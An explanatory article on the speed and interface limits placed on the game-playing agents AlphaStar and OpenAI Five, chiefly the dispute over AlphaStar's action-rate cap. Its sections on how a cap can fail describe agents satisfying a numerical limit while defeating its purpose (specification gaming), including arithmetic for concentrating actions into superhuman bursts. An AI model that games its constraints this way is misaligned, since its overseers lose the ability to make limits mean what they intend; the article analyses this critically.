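# Interface and action-space restrictions on game-playing agents such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

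## Why game-playing agents were given human limits

DeepMind built AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five, which learned to play Dota 2. Both programs played well enough to beat professionals. Each connects to its game through a software interface that delivers data about the state of play and accepts commands, rather than through a screen and mouse. Such an interface can carry far more information and far more commands than human eyes and hands can manage. A program with free use of it might win without making better decisions than its opponent.

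Developers restricted what game-playing programs, or agents, such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could see and do. Some restrictions applied to the interface, such as how much of the map an agent saw in full. Others applied to the action space, which is the set of commands an agent can choose from, or to how fast it could issue them. Any claim that a machine plays StarCraft or Dota "at a professional level" depends on these restrictions, and people have argued over them since the first public matches.

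### The games

Both games run in real time, so the situation keeps changing whether or not a player acts. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues point out in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* that players must therefore choose their actions within fractions of a second, sometimes for hundreds of soldiers at once.

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different buildings and fighting units. A player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game, typically after ten minutes or so. Fog of war hides enemy units unless one of the player's own units is close enough to see them. The screen shows only part of the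 map in detail, beside a small overview of the whole, and the player has to move this view, called the camera, to look closely at anything elsewhere.

Dota 2, made by Valve, is a game for two teams of five. Their bases are in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, chosen before the match from a pool that numbered 117 when OpenAI Five played. Weak soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, march in streams towards each base. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items, which a courier can deliver to them on the map. Fog of war applies here too, though teammates share what they see. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

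StarCraft and Dota 2 reward different kinds of dexterity. A StarCraft player runs a whole army and an economy, so the usual measure is speed, in actions per minute (APM). Professionals make more than 300, according to Scientific American. APM includes repeated and useless commands, so StarCraft II also reports effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out the redundant ones. Speed matters most in micro, the fine control of individual units in combat, where an outnumbered player can come out ahead by pulling back wounded soldiers or concentrating fire. A Dota 2 player controls one hero, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the key measure as reaction time, the delay between an event and the player's first response to it.

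### The agents

At the centre of each program is a policy, a neural network that turns observations into probabilities over actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, write AlphaStar's policy as

π_θ(a_t | s_t, z) = P[a_t | s_t, z]

Here a_t is the action at step t, s_t is everything the agent has observed and done so far, z is a summary of a strategy from a human game, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The agent draws an action from these probabilities, sends it to the game and receives a new observation. Each cycle is one agent step, which may span several game frames. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame. AlphaStar's steps vary in length because each action includes a choice of how long to wait before observing again.

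Both agents improved mainly through self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. OpenAI Five started from random parameters and played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict the commands in 971,000 recorded human games, then placed it in a league of saved versions, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

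Restrictions were needed because the reward, which determines which behaviour the learning algorithm reinforces during training, does not distinguish planning from inhuman reflexes. AlphaStar's basic reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, regardless of how the agent won. DeepMind added terms that pulled AlphaStar towards human play, including a penalty for drifting away from the policy it had learned from human games, but their purpose was to keep the agent trying a variety of strategies. OpenAI also rewarded its agents during the game for gold, kills and similar quantities that human players track. When OpenAI (2018) rewarded an earlier one-against-one agent for the result alone, training ran about ten times slower and stalled for a while. These intermediate rewards do not solve the problem either, since a kill earns the same credit whether it took foresight or a perfectly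 timed click.

The following dates matter for the later sections. The AlphaStar dates up to July 2019 come from *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), and the Dota 2 dates come from OpenAI's own accounts.

- **November 2016:** DeepMind and Blizzard announce a joint project on StarCraft II.
- **August 2017:** DeepMind releases tools for connecting programs to StarCraft II. In the same month an OpenAI agent beats top professionals at one-against-one Dota 2.
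- **June 2018:** OpenAI presents OpenAI Five, which at this stage beats amateur teams at a reduced version of the game.
- **December 2018:** AlphaStar beats two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each, in private.
- **January 2019:** DeepMind publishes those results, and MaNa beats a newer version, with a limited camera, in a live match.
- **April 2019:** OpenAI Five beats OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. It then wins 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.
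- **July 2019:** DeepMind and Blizzard announce that AlphaStar will play anonymously on the European ladder, the public ranking system. The final version reaches Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and a rating above 99.8% of ranked players.

### Superhuman hands, ordinary strategy

Hobbyists had shown what StarCraft units can do under a script's control well before these agents existed. In April 2011, two players posted a script on a StarCraft forum under the title *Automaton 2000 micro bot*. In one demonstration, it sends 100 zerglings, small and cheap creatures that fight at close range, against 20 siege tanks, whose shells damage everything near the point of impact. Zerglings normally run in a pack, so each shell kills several. Because the tanks choose their targets predictably, the script predicts which zergling a tank is about to hit and scatters the others before the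 shell lands. All 20 tanks died, and 19 zerglings survived. In a second demonstration, 20 marines, who are ordinary riflemen, defeated 40 banelings, creatures that explode among their enemies, without any losses.

The script needed about 8,000 APM for the zerglings and 15,000 for the marines. Korzekwa estimates that a very fast human averages well over 300 APM for several minutes and passes 600 in five-second bursts, many of them padded with repeated keystrokes. The script's makers tried the same manoeuvres by hand and reported failing horribly.

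Superhuman speed and vision undermine part of StarCraft II's design. Siege tanks are a sensible purchase against a swarm if the opponent can't steer a hundred creatures one by one, but they are overpriced against a program that can. Vinyals and colleagues write that the designers had human limitations in mind, and that "removing those constraints changes the nature of the game". Similarly, attacking in two places at once works well against an opponent who can only look at one of them, but much less well against a program that sees the whole map.

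The academic bots played an older game, StarCraft: Brood War, through a programming interface that put no limit on the number of actions. According to Churchill (2016), in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, a Berkeley program named Overmind won the main event of the first contest, in 2010. It relied on mutalisks, agile flying units that circled the enemy base and picked off undefended targets. The contest also included micro tournaments, in which two small armies fought each other. A strong amateur later played the winner of one of these tournaments and described the result on the EIS Blog of the research group that ran the contest. He lost all three match-ups but won two individual games.

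None of this made the bots good at StarCraft. The amateur also wrote that even the best bot could not beat an expert at the full game. Overmind's team said they kept it out of the 2011 contest because it lost easily to early attacks by any of the three races. In 2017 Song Byung-gu, one of the world's best players, played four bots in Seoul and beat them all in a total of 27 minutes. One of the four ran at 19,000 APM, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. Song said the bots lost because their strategy was too cautious.

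Raw speed was not enough to beat a professional, but it could still let a mediocre strategist beat a better one, and the score would not show whether speed or strategy had decided the game. This was the main worry for DeepMind and OpenAI, since neither had taken up video games to build programs that clicked quickly. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI state their goal as the study of strategic planning and high-level decision-making. DeepMind's 2017 tools for StarCraft II already limited how fast a program could play, to make games against humans fairer, according to MIT Technology Review's *An old-fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*.

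### What the restrictions were for

The restrictions on the two agents look alike on paper, as lists of things the agent may not do, but they served different purposes.

Some restrictions on game-playing agents imitate the limits of a human body. AlphaStar had a capped action rate, a camera that gave it full information about only one part of the map, and delays between seeing and acting. OpenAI Five's average reaction time was longer in 2019 than in 2018, and close to a typical human's. These limits apply only to the machine, and someone has to decide how strict they should be. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted idea of fairness for such matches, and they consulted professional players and Blizzard staff when setting AlphaStar's conditions. The practice has continued since both projects ended. In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged T1, the League of Legends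 world champions, to a match against the model Grok 5. According to the International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the model would watch a monitor through a camera and would react and click no faster than a professional. As of April 2026 the match had no date.

Other restrictions simplify the game. OpenAI Five played only 17 of the 117 heroes. Its matches excluded several items that let one player control extra units, and hand-written scripts, not the policy, handled item purchases and the courier. Berner and colleagues give engineering reasons: controlling several units at once would have added technical complexity, and the agent reached a superhuman level before they had replaced the scripts. OpenAI had similarly described most of its 2018 restrictions as parts of the game it had not yet integrated. AlphaStar's first matches against professionals were also simplified,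 to one race on one map. Some of these simplifications, like the short list of heroes, applied to the human opponents too.

The last group of restrictions removes moves that are not available anyway. A hero cannot cast a spell that is still recharging, and a player cannot train a soldier without the building that produces it. In 2018, OpenAI counted 170,000 possible actions per hero, of which only around 1,000 were valid at an average moment (leaving aside continuous choices, such as exact positions). An invalid-action mask lists the actions that are unavailable in the current state, and the program sets their probability to zero before the agent draws an action. The mask only stops the agent from trying commands that would have no effect.

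Of these restrictions, only the human limits are meant to rule out ways of winning. Developers cap APM because they think some victories would not count. They leave out heroes to make the problem solvable with the available engineers and computers, and they mask illegal moves to speed up learning. A restriction's effects can still go beyond its purpose. Removing the items that multiply a player's units also removed a part of Dota 2 where machine precision might have been a large advantage, whether or not anyone at OpenAI considered this.

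### How a restriction can fail

A restriction fails most obviously when the agent breaks it. This was a problem in the Brood War contests, where bots could issue any number of commands and so could make buildings slide across the ground or walk soldiers over walls, which the game's developers never intended. The organisers banned such tricks as cheating but had to catch them by watching the games. In 2011 the schedule grew from about 60 games to 2,340, too many to watch, and the organisers began to require every entrant's source code, partly for this reason. DeepMind took the simpler approach of passing AlphaStar's commands through a monitoring layer that enforces the action limit, so the agent cannot exceed it.

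The developers wanted the agent to win by making good decisions, and a numerical limit enforced by software is only a proxy for that goal. An agent can obey such a limit exactly without serving its purpose. This resembles what AI safety researchers call specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

A cap on the number of actions in a given period still lets the agent choose when to use them and on what. Korzekwa reviewed replays of AlphaStar's games against MaNa and found that the agent was fastest in battle, when every command mattered. It seemed to save much of its allowance for these moments. In the game Korzekwa examined most closely, MaNa was fastest early on, when he was switching back and forth between groups of units for no obvious purpose. MaNa was the faster of the two by a simple count of actions.

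An agent may also gain an advantage from an ability that no rule covers. Even under the 2019 conditions, AlphaStar could select any set of units anywhere on the map and target places outside the camera more accurately than a person can. It also received information that human players must infer or remember, such as how long until an enemy unit can attack again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge these abilities but argue that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit them because its play was grounded in human games. Their evidence is a statement by TLO, a professional-level player who was also a member of the team and a co-author of the paper. OpenAI Five received the health, position and items of every visible hero at every step, which a human player has to look up by clicking.

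A restriction may also create an advantage that the full game does not offer, and simplifications are the most likely to do so. In 2018 OpenAI Five was playing the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 a day, all in the reduced version, while its opponents had learned the complete one. Leaving out a hero or an item can also remove the usual counter to a strategy the agent favours. A change to a minor rule, such as the courier rule in OpenAI Five's early matches, can make a style of play effective when it would otherwise run out of supplies.

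## AlphaStar's first action-rate cap and the matches against professionals

AlphaStar won all ten of its private games against TLO and MaNa in December 2018, playing under a cap on its action rate. DeepMind showed the games in a broadcast on 24 January 2019. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the map Catalyst, the only matchup and map DeepMind had trained these agents to play.

TLO, a professional Zerg player, played his five games on 12 December as Protoss instead of his main race. DeepMind rated his Protoss at Grandmaster level in *AlphaStar* (2019), the article that announced the results. TLO put himself in the top 1% of Protoss players but would not call himself a professional at it, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players*. MaNa, who played on 19 December, specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind placed him among the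 ten strongest Protoss players. AlphaStar had also trained for another week by then. Korzekwa calculated from DeepMind's league results that agents with as much training as TLO's opponents lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa.

Each man met a different agent in every game. DeepMind drew them from its training league, where it had given some agents an extra incentive to build particular units, so a weakness that a player spotted in one game might be gone in the next. MaNa said afterwards that he had no idea what to expect. He saw signs of an early all-out attack, defended too heavily and let his economy slip. Some of the 5–0 score therefore probably came from unfamiliarity and had nothing to do with speed. (MaNa's win in the live January match is why *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the esports site TL.net, has that score.)

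The most disputed fight came in the fourth game against MaNa. His army had many immortals, armoured walkers that normally beat stalkers, the light, mobile shooters that AlphaStar often built. AlphaStar attacked with stalkers from three sides, across an area wider than one screen, and controlled them individually on each side. It won a battle that a human with the same army would have expected to lose. During the fight, the game's display showed AlphaStar well above 1,000 APM, and viewers asked how that could happen under a limit.

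### Four limits on speed

Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, gave the details within days of the broadcast. DeepMind had set four limits at once, each on the agent's average action rate over a different length of time. The software dropped any actions that exceeded a limit.

| Length of window | Limit on the average | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
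| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

The last column is the limit multiplied by the window's share of a minute, so the 5-second window allows 600 × 5/60 = 50 actions. The permitted rate falls as the window gets longer, so the agent could reach its highest rate only in short bursts. If it fought at 600 APM for ten seconds, it would use up the 100 actions of the 15-second window and have to stop for five seconds. The 30-second limit would then leave it only 60 actions for the next fifteen seconds. Vinyals said that the values came from human statistics and that the team had consulted TLO and Blizzard.

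None of the four limits controls how actions are spaced within a window. An agent can spread the 50 actions allowed in five seconds evenly, at 600 APM throughout, or issue all 50 in two seconds, at 1,500 APM, and do nothing for the other three. Both patterns average 600 APM over the window.

If the software checks the last 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds at every moment, an agent could fit six of these two-second, 50-action bursts into a minute by starting them at seconds 0, 5, 15, 30, 35 and 45. No 5-second stretch would contain more than 50 actions, because a stretch that includes the end of one burst includes only the start of the next. No 15-second stretch would contain more than 100, and no 30-second stretch more than 150, which is ten below the limit. The minute would contain exactly 300. The spacing repeats every 30 seconds, so an agent could follow this pattern for a whole game, acting at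 1,500 APM for twelve seconds of each minute and taking no actions in the other 48.

The game's clock would have slowed AlphaStar down slightly. StarCraft II advances 22.4 times a second at competitive speed, and AlphaStar issues one action per agent step, so it could issue at most about 1,344 actions a minute. At that rate, 50 actions take a little over 2.2 seconds instead of two, and the pattern of six bursts still fits.

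The published description doesn't specify whether the windows were fixed blocks laid end to end, which would have made the cap looser. With fixed blocks, the agent could have taken 50 actions at the end of one block and 50 at the start of the next, for a total of 100 actions in about four and a half seconds.

Viewers saw APM figures above DeepMind's limits mostly because Blizzard's display counts actions differently. DeepMind counted each of the agent's actions once. Blizzard's display counts a command with a target, such as an order to attack or to move somewhere, as two actions, a command without a target as one, and a camera movement as zero. Fifty targeted commands in five seconds would therefore appear as 1,200 APM, even though the agent was at DeepMind's limit of 600.

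Momentary readings of 1,500 are harder to explain. The display averages the last five seconds, so a reading of 1,500 requires at least 63 actions in that time, even if every one counts double. A cap measured over a rolling window would allow only 50. Measuring it over fixed blocks of time would account for the difference. The difference might also come from the game's clock, because five seconds of nominal game time last about 3.6 real seconds at StarCraft II's competitive speed. Either could explain the readings without AlphaStar having bypassed the software limit.

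### What the replays show

DeepMind released the replays of all the matches, which list every command each player gave. Korzekwa counted these commands for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, and looked most closely at the second game against MaNa.

Over that whole game, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. In the fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 and MaNa 615. On these numbers alone, the cap seems to have been stricter than necessary.

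MaNa and AlphaStar reached their peaks with very different commands. MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was idly switching between a hotkey for his workers and one for the building that produces them. Players may do this to warm up their fingers or to watch two things at once. AlphaStar's peak came near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. It was moving units into MaNa's base in a tight group, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable defenders, lifting other defenders off the ground with a special ability, and sending units after MaNa's workers once most of his army was dead. It also gave a few production orders at home.

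AlphaStar's peak rate works out to about 41 actions in five seconds, and MaNa's to about 51. If the two counts are comparable, MaNa's idle hotkey switching would have exceeded AlphaStar's limit by one action.

To test how much such extra clicking matters, Korzekwa played two games against StarCraft II's built-in opponent, one normally and one with as many pointless commands as he could manage. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he judged that the games went about equally well. He describes himself as a weak player and stopped the extra clicking during battles, so this is only an illustration, but a whole-game average is plausibly a poor measure of how well someone uses the mouse and keyboard.

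A fair comparison requires knowing how fast humans act in combat, which Korzekwa measured from tournament replays. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit who the fastest professionals were and collected 51 replays with at least one of them. He discarded files that the current version of the game could not open and games that repeated a player, a map or a pairing of races, which left 15. For each player he took the three highest five-second peaks in action rate, then watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He added two to four more five-second stretches of combat per player, and he took about ten peaks from each of the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa.

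Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. Korzekwa found that during the high peaks the player was also giving orders to train units or repeating clicks. For example, Joona "Serral" Sotala, then one of the top players in the world, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds while finishing two battles, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key to turn a batch of larvae into soldiers. Korzekwa was not confident that any human in his sample exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat without these kinds of extra actions.

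In the five games against MaNa, Korzekwa found 14 combat bursts in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds, and six in which it averaged more than 500 for longer than five seconds. In every game it won, its fastest burst was at least close to 500. One professional in the human sample won a tournament game with a combat peak of 215 APM, about 18 actions in five seconds, though Korzekwa may have missed a faster moment in that game. A person can apparently win at that level with less than half AlphaStar's peak speed.

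Korzekwa lists several weaknesses in his method. The sample depends on a few people's suggestions. He is not an expert, and he judged by eye what counted as combat. Scelight, the program he used to read the replays, seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the bins are only five seconds long. It also leaves out some actions, such as camera movements, and he did not check which. He chose five-second bins because other people in the StarCraft community were using them.

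These problems do not all bias the result in the same direction. He deliberately looked for fast humans, which raises the human figures and favors AlphaStar in the comparison. The five-second bins also favor AlphaStar, because they count 50 actions in two seconds the same as 50 in five, and AlphaStar was more capable of the shorter burst. His judgment of what counts as combat is a bigger problem because the gap between the two players depends on it, but a few misjudged cases would not close a gap between 200–350 and 400–500. The absolute numbers are less reliable than the gap. For the second game, his averages for both players are about a third below DeepMind's averages for the matches as a whole, so either that game was unusually slow or the two sources counted differently.

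Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match against MaNa, and that AlphaStar "probably" won through speed. He added that this was harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics believed. The replays support the claim that speed influenced the match better than the claim that it decided the match, because they show that AlphaStar fought faster than people do but not what would have happened if it had fought at human speed.

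MaNa's account supports Korzekwa. He said unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's play and that AlphaStar came out ahead whenever the armies were of similar size. He remembered few moments that depended on a difficult decision, and he attributed his defeat mainly to mechanics, the physical side of playing.

A reader in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made a reasonable case that AlphaStar's advantage came from better clicks rather than more of them. The reader argued that the stalker battle was exceptional and that in most of its fights, with six to ten units, AlphaStar acted about as fast as the human. This is partly compatible with Korzekwa's findings, since most of the playing time in the five games fell outside the 14 bursts. But one battle can decide a StarCraft game, and the bursts came in battles. Better clicks could also mean either better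 choices or a cursor that never misses, and the speed figures do not show which.

### The chart that DeepMind published

In its article, DeepMind had argued the opposite, concluding that AlphaStar won through better decisions, both large and small, rather than through a superior click-rate, faster reactions or its direct connection to the game. A chart of each player's APM distribution gave averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind described AlphaStar's average as significantly lower than the professionals', though it acknowledged that the agent's actions "may be more precise".

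TLO's average of 678 APM is more than eleven actions a second for a whole match, far beyond even a very fast human. On 29 January, five days after publication, DeepMind added a clarification. TLO used rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command for as long as a key stays down, and a key binding that moves units between control groups (sets of units that a player can select with one key). Both inflated his count. According to Korzekwa, a keyboard with the right settings can repeat a key more than 100 times a second. Holding a key down for half a second would then register as 50 actions, AlphaStar's entire allowance for five seconds.

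The same clarification stated that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than those of both players.

Critics objected to the impression the chart gave as well as to TLO's inflated figures. Those figures extended the range of human speeds so far that AlphaStar's fastest moments seemed to fall comfortably within it. When AlphaStar was compared with MaNa alone, the averages were closer together and AlphaStar's bursts stood out. People who knew StarCraft would have ignored the averages and looked at speed in battle, but others were likely to conclude that AlphaStar had been the slower player.

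PC Gamer reported that AlphaStar's average APM was lower than TLO's and that it had won "not through preternatural speed" but through strategies it had presumably picked up from data. TL.net's report, written for people who follow the game, explained that DeepMind had restricted AlphaStar's speed to keep it in line with human professionals, then listed the three averages.

Readers also argued about DeepMind's motives. One participant in the LessWrong discussion saw the chart as strong evidence of malicious misrepresentation or wilful ignorance by some, possibly small, part of the team. Others thought an honest mistake more likely. DeepMind had openly described the single map, the single race and the agents' view of the whole map, and it had asked TLO about the speed limits, so it was unclear why it would mislead people on this one point. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

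Whatever the motive, DeepMind's conclusion that click-rate did not decide the games was poorly supported. AlphaStar's lower average action rate could not show that speed was unimportant, because the bursts could still matter. The article also compared two newly trained agents, one with the whole-map view and one that had to move a camera, and they reached nearly the same rating on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. This comparison bears on how much the view mattered, but it did not test click-rate, and the article reports no agent trained under a stricter speed limit. Even after the clarification, the article contains both the admission about effective bursts and the conclusion about click-rate.

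Using effective APM instead of APM would have improved the chart but not settled the dispute. According to *Actions per Minute*, an article on the StarCraft encyclopedia Liquipedia, tools for the original StarCraft calculated effective APM by assuming that certain commands were redundant. The article calls this a strong assumption because it implies that there is one effective way to play. A tool may discard a correction because it looks like a repeat, or count a useless order because it looks new. Korzekwa had the same difficulty when he tried by hand to separate careful combat commands from production orders and nervous clicking.

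### Did imitation push the cap up?

Aleksi Pietikäinen, a critic of the matches, proposed a reason why DeepMind chose such loose limits on AlphaStar's actions in an essay published soon after the broadcast. He suggested that the agent's superhuman speed could be a makeshift fix for a problem with imitation learning, its initial training on human games.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion summarised the argument as follows. Human players click far more than they need to, and a network that learns to copy them learns the useless clicks too. Under a strict cap, those clicks would leave the agent too few actions to discover good unit control. DeepMind therefore raised the cap to make room for them, which also allowed the agent to issue useful commands in battle at a rate no human can match.

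Vinyals confirmed that AlphaStar had picked up habits of needless action. He said that the agents often repeated move orders, gave workers unnecessary commands and, where they controlled a camera, flickered it early in the game. He thought these habits might well come from imitating human players, and DeepMind's penalty for drifting away from human play also tended to preserve them. This seems to conflict with Korzekwa's description of AlphaStar's combat bursts as free of needless clicks, but both can be true if the agent repeated itself mainly outside battle.

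The claim that useless clicks got in the way of learning has weaker support. Vinyals said that the team had earlier trained agents with very low APM limits and that these "did not micro at all". Pietikäinen's account would explain this result, but so would simpler ones. An agent with very few actions might do best to use them on its economy, because each order to a building is worth more than a small adjustment to one soldier. It would then ignore micro even if it wasted no clicks. Telling the explanations apart would require a count of the low-APM agents' redundant actions, which DeepMind did not publish.

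Nothing supports the claim that DeepMind raised the cap for this reason. The team's stated reason was that the numbers matched human statistics. Korzekwa's measurements suggest how that comparison could have gone wrong without any problem in training. The 5-second limit of 600 APM is very close to the 550–600 APM that the professionals he measured often reached outside combat. If DeepMind took its figures from everything that fast players do, AlphaStar's allowance would have included the padding. A limit based on the same professionals' usual combat peaks of 200–350 APM would have allowed 17 to 29 actions in five seconds instead of 50.

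A participant in the LessWrong discussion also objected to the logic of the argument. If AlphaStar's clicks in its fast moments were useless, its APM exaggerated its real speed, and the matches were fairer than they looked. If those clicks were effective, the complaint is about effective speed, and useless clicking is irrelevant. The objection is right about any single moment. But as the participant acknowledged, Pietikäinen's argument could still hold if the agent needed a high cap early in training, when it clicked wastefully, and kept the allowance after it learned to use its actions better. DeepMind would then have had to lower the cap at the end, and it did not.

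The hypothesis explains how a cap can end up too high, but only its first step has direct support. The published numbers fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the limit came from human totals and was applied to an agent that did not pad its action count.

### What it means to get around the cap

There is no evidence that AlphaStar exceeded its speed limit, even in the highest readings on the game's display, if that is what people mean when they say it found a way around the limit.

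Training can produce AlphaStar's mix of slow play and fast battles without the network planning to exploit the action-rate cap, or even representing it. David Silver, another of the project's leaders, explained that the agent first learned how long to wait between actions from human games, and that reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten these waits. If short waits in battle led to wins, training made them more likely. Useless clicks in quiet periods gained nothing, so training did little to reinforce them.

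AlphaStar also could not save unused actions over a whole game, because the longest window was 60 seconds. Its slow opening minutes therefore gave it no extra actions for a battle several minutes later. At most, it could hold back shortly before a fight, and the replays do not show whether it did so or simply had little to do.

Humans also concentrate their useful actions. Liquipedia's article includes a graph of effective APM from a game of the original StarCraft, in which both players' activity rises late in the game and the winner's reaches a peak, probably during a final attack. The timing of AlphaStar's peaks was unremarkable, but they were unusually high and contained unusually few wasted actions.

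TLO partly defended the limits, pointing out that under a hard cap, an agent that used all its actions on one fight was vulnerable elsewhere. This vulnerability was brief, because even after two full bursts in a row the agent had to wait only five seconds before it could act again. If the fight had already destroyed the opposing army, the opponent had little left with which to exploit the pause.

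The cap also seems to have been loose. In the decisive battle of the second game, AlphaStar used about 41 of its 50 allowed actions in the fastest five seconds, assuming that Scelight counts actions as DeepMind's software did. It could exceed human speed in combat without reaching the cap. AlphaStar benefited because the cap limited its average speed but was high enough over short periods to permit superhuman unit control.

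DeepMind changed the limits before AlphaStar played against the public. In October 2019 it described the new version as having "stronger limits on the frequency of its actions", which it had set with TLO.

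## The tighter cap of 2019 and tests of how much speed mattered

The final version of AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, while the agents that beat MaNa could take 50. The monitoring layer between the agent and the game enforced the new cap, which Vinyals and colleagues describe in their October 2019 *Nature* paper.

At 22 actions every five seconds, an agent could take 264 actions a minute, 12% fewer than the 300 allowed under the four-window cap. The five-second allowance fell by 56%, so the change mostly affected bursts, which critics of the first matches had complained about.

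In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals said that AlphaStar could never take more than 22 actions within five seconds, and that limits over longer windows still applied and kept its average rate reasonable. The *Nature* paper gives only the five-second figure.

Like the earlier cap, this one does not control how the agent spaces its actions inside the window. The game advances every 45 milliseconds, and AlphaStar can request its next observation at the next advance, so 22 actions fit into 22 × 45 = 990 milliseconds. In principle, the agent could use its whole allowance in one second and then wait four seconds. In live play, it also needed about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act on it, which would rule out such a burst if it had to finish each step before starting the next. Vinyals and colleagues do not say whether steps could overlap.

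AlphaStar usually ran well below the limit. On average it requested a delay of about 370 milliseconds before its next observation, which gives 13 or 14 steps in five seconds. DeepMind also tested limits from zero to twice the cap in games between copies of a version trained only to imitate human play. The chosen cap did not affect that version's performance.

### Why the game counted more than 264 actions a minute

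In its ladder games, AlphaStar peaked at 755 APM as Terran, 621 as Protoss and 1,192 as Zerg. These figures don't mean that the agent broke its cap, because the game and the monitoring layer counted different things.

When DeepMind announced the *Nature* results, it explained that one agent action consists of a selection of units, an ability and a target, which the game can count as up to three actions when it calculates APM. Twenty-two such actions in five seconds would count as 66, or 792 APM. Camera movements, by contrast, use up the agent's allowance but add nothing to its APM. The Terran and Protoss maxima are below 792, so the difference in counting alone could explain them.

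It can't explain the Zerg maximum, but duplicate actions might. The cap covers only non-duplicate actions, and AlphaStar's action format includes a "repeat" field, which sets whether the game issues the same action several times. Repeated orders are especially useful to Zerg players, as when Serral held down a key to turn larvae into soldiers. A repeated order from AlphaStar could likewise have counted as one action under the cap but registered as many. This explanation is plausible, but Vinyals and colleagues do not break the peaks down by command.

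Combining a selection and a command in one action also gives the agent an advantage, because a person has to select units before giving the order. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a Zerg agent built at Tencent with a similar action format, and calls this ability superhuman. The agent's EPM was 80–85% of its APM. An earlier version had to select in one step and command in a later one, and after imitation training its EPM was only about 50% of its APM. The gap is large, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

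This makes the new cap looser than it appears, though it was still much tighter than the old one. Korzekwa's measurements imply that professionals usually peak at 17 to 29 actions per five seconds in combat, a range that includes 22. But he counts selections as separate actions, so 22 of AlphaStar's actions could equal 44 or more human actions.

### AlphaStar beside its human opponents

Vinyals and colleagues published the distribution of action rates for AlphaStar Final and for human players in the ladder games. In the table, only one reading in a thousand exceeded the 99.9th percentile.

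| Race | Player | Mean APM | 99.9th percentile APM | Maximum APM | Mean EPM | 99.9th percentile EPM | Maximum EPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 789 | 890 | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 907 | 1,814 | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 | 211 | 655 | 823 |
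| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's APM was lower than the humans' on every measure and with every race. Its peak EPM was also lower, but its average EPM was higher, by 5% as Terran, 13% as Protoss and 3% as Zerg. Its average was higher because the game discarded roughly a third of the humans' actions as redundant, compared with 9% of AlphaStar's as Terran or Protoss and 19% as Zerg.

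The human peaks are less informative than they look. The highest Zerg reading, 4,199 APM, is 70 actions a second, which must come from a key that repeats while the player holds it down, as with TLO's hotkeys in DeepMind's January chart. EPM has the same problem, since the game accepted 4,166 of those 4,199 actions as effective. The highest Protoss APM and EPM readings are identical, so the game discarded no actions. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar's peak statistics were substantially lower than those of humans. Their figures support this, but the human peaks again include bursts generated by held keys.

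The distributions also cover whole games without separating out battles, so the paper offers no equivalent of Korzekwa's comparison for the final agent. AlphaStar's Protoss agent reached 537 APM at the 99.9th percentile, while the professionals Korzekwa studied usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. However, he used a different counting tool, and some of AlphaStar's fastest moments may have come outside fights. The final agent might still have fought faster than a person can, though less often and by a smaller margin than in the first matches.

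Ruo-Ze Liu, who had built a small-scale reproduction of AlphaStar, examined 90 AlphaStar replays in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (2021). Liu reports that the final Protoss agent averaged fewer APM than its opponents (200 against 247) but more EPM (182 against 154), the same pattern as in DeepMind's averages. Just over four minutes into one game between two Protoss players, the human was acting at 461 APM but only 48 EPM, while AlphaStar's APM and EPM were both 221.

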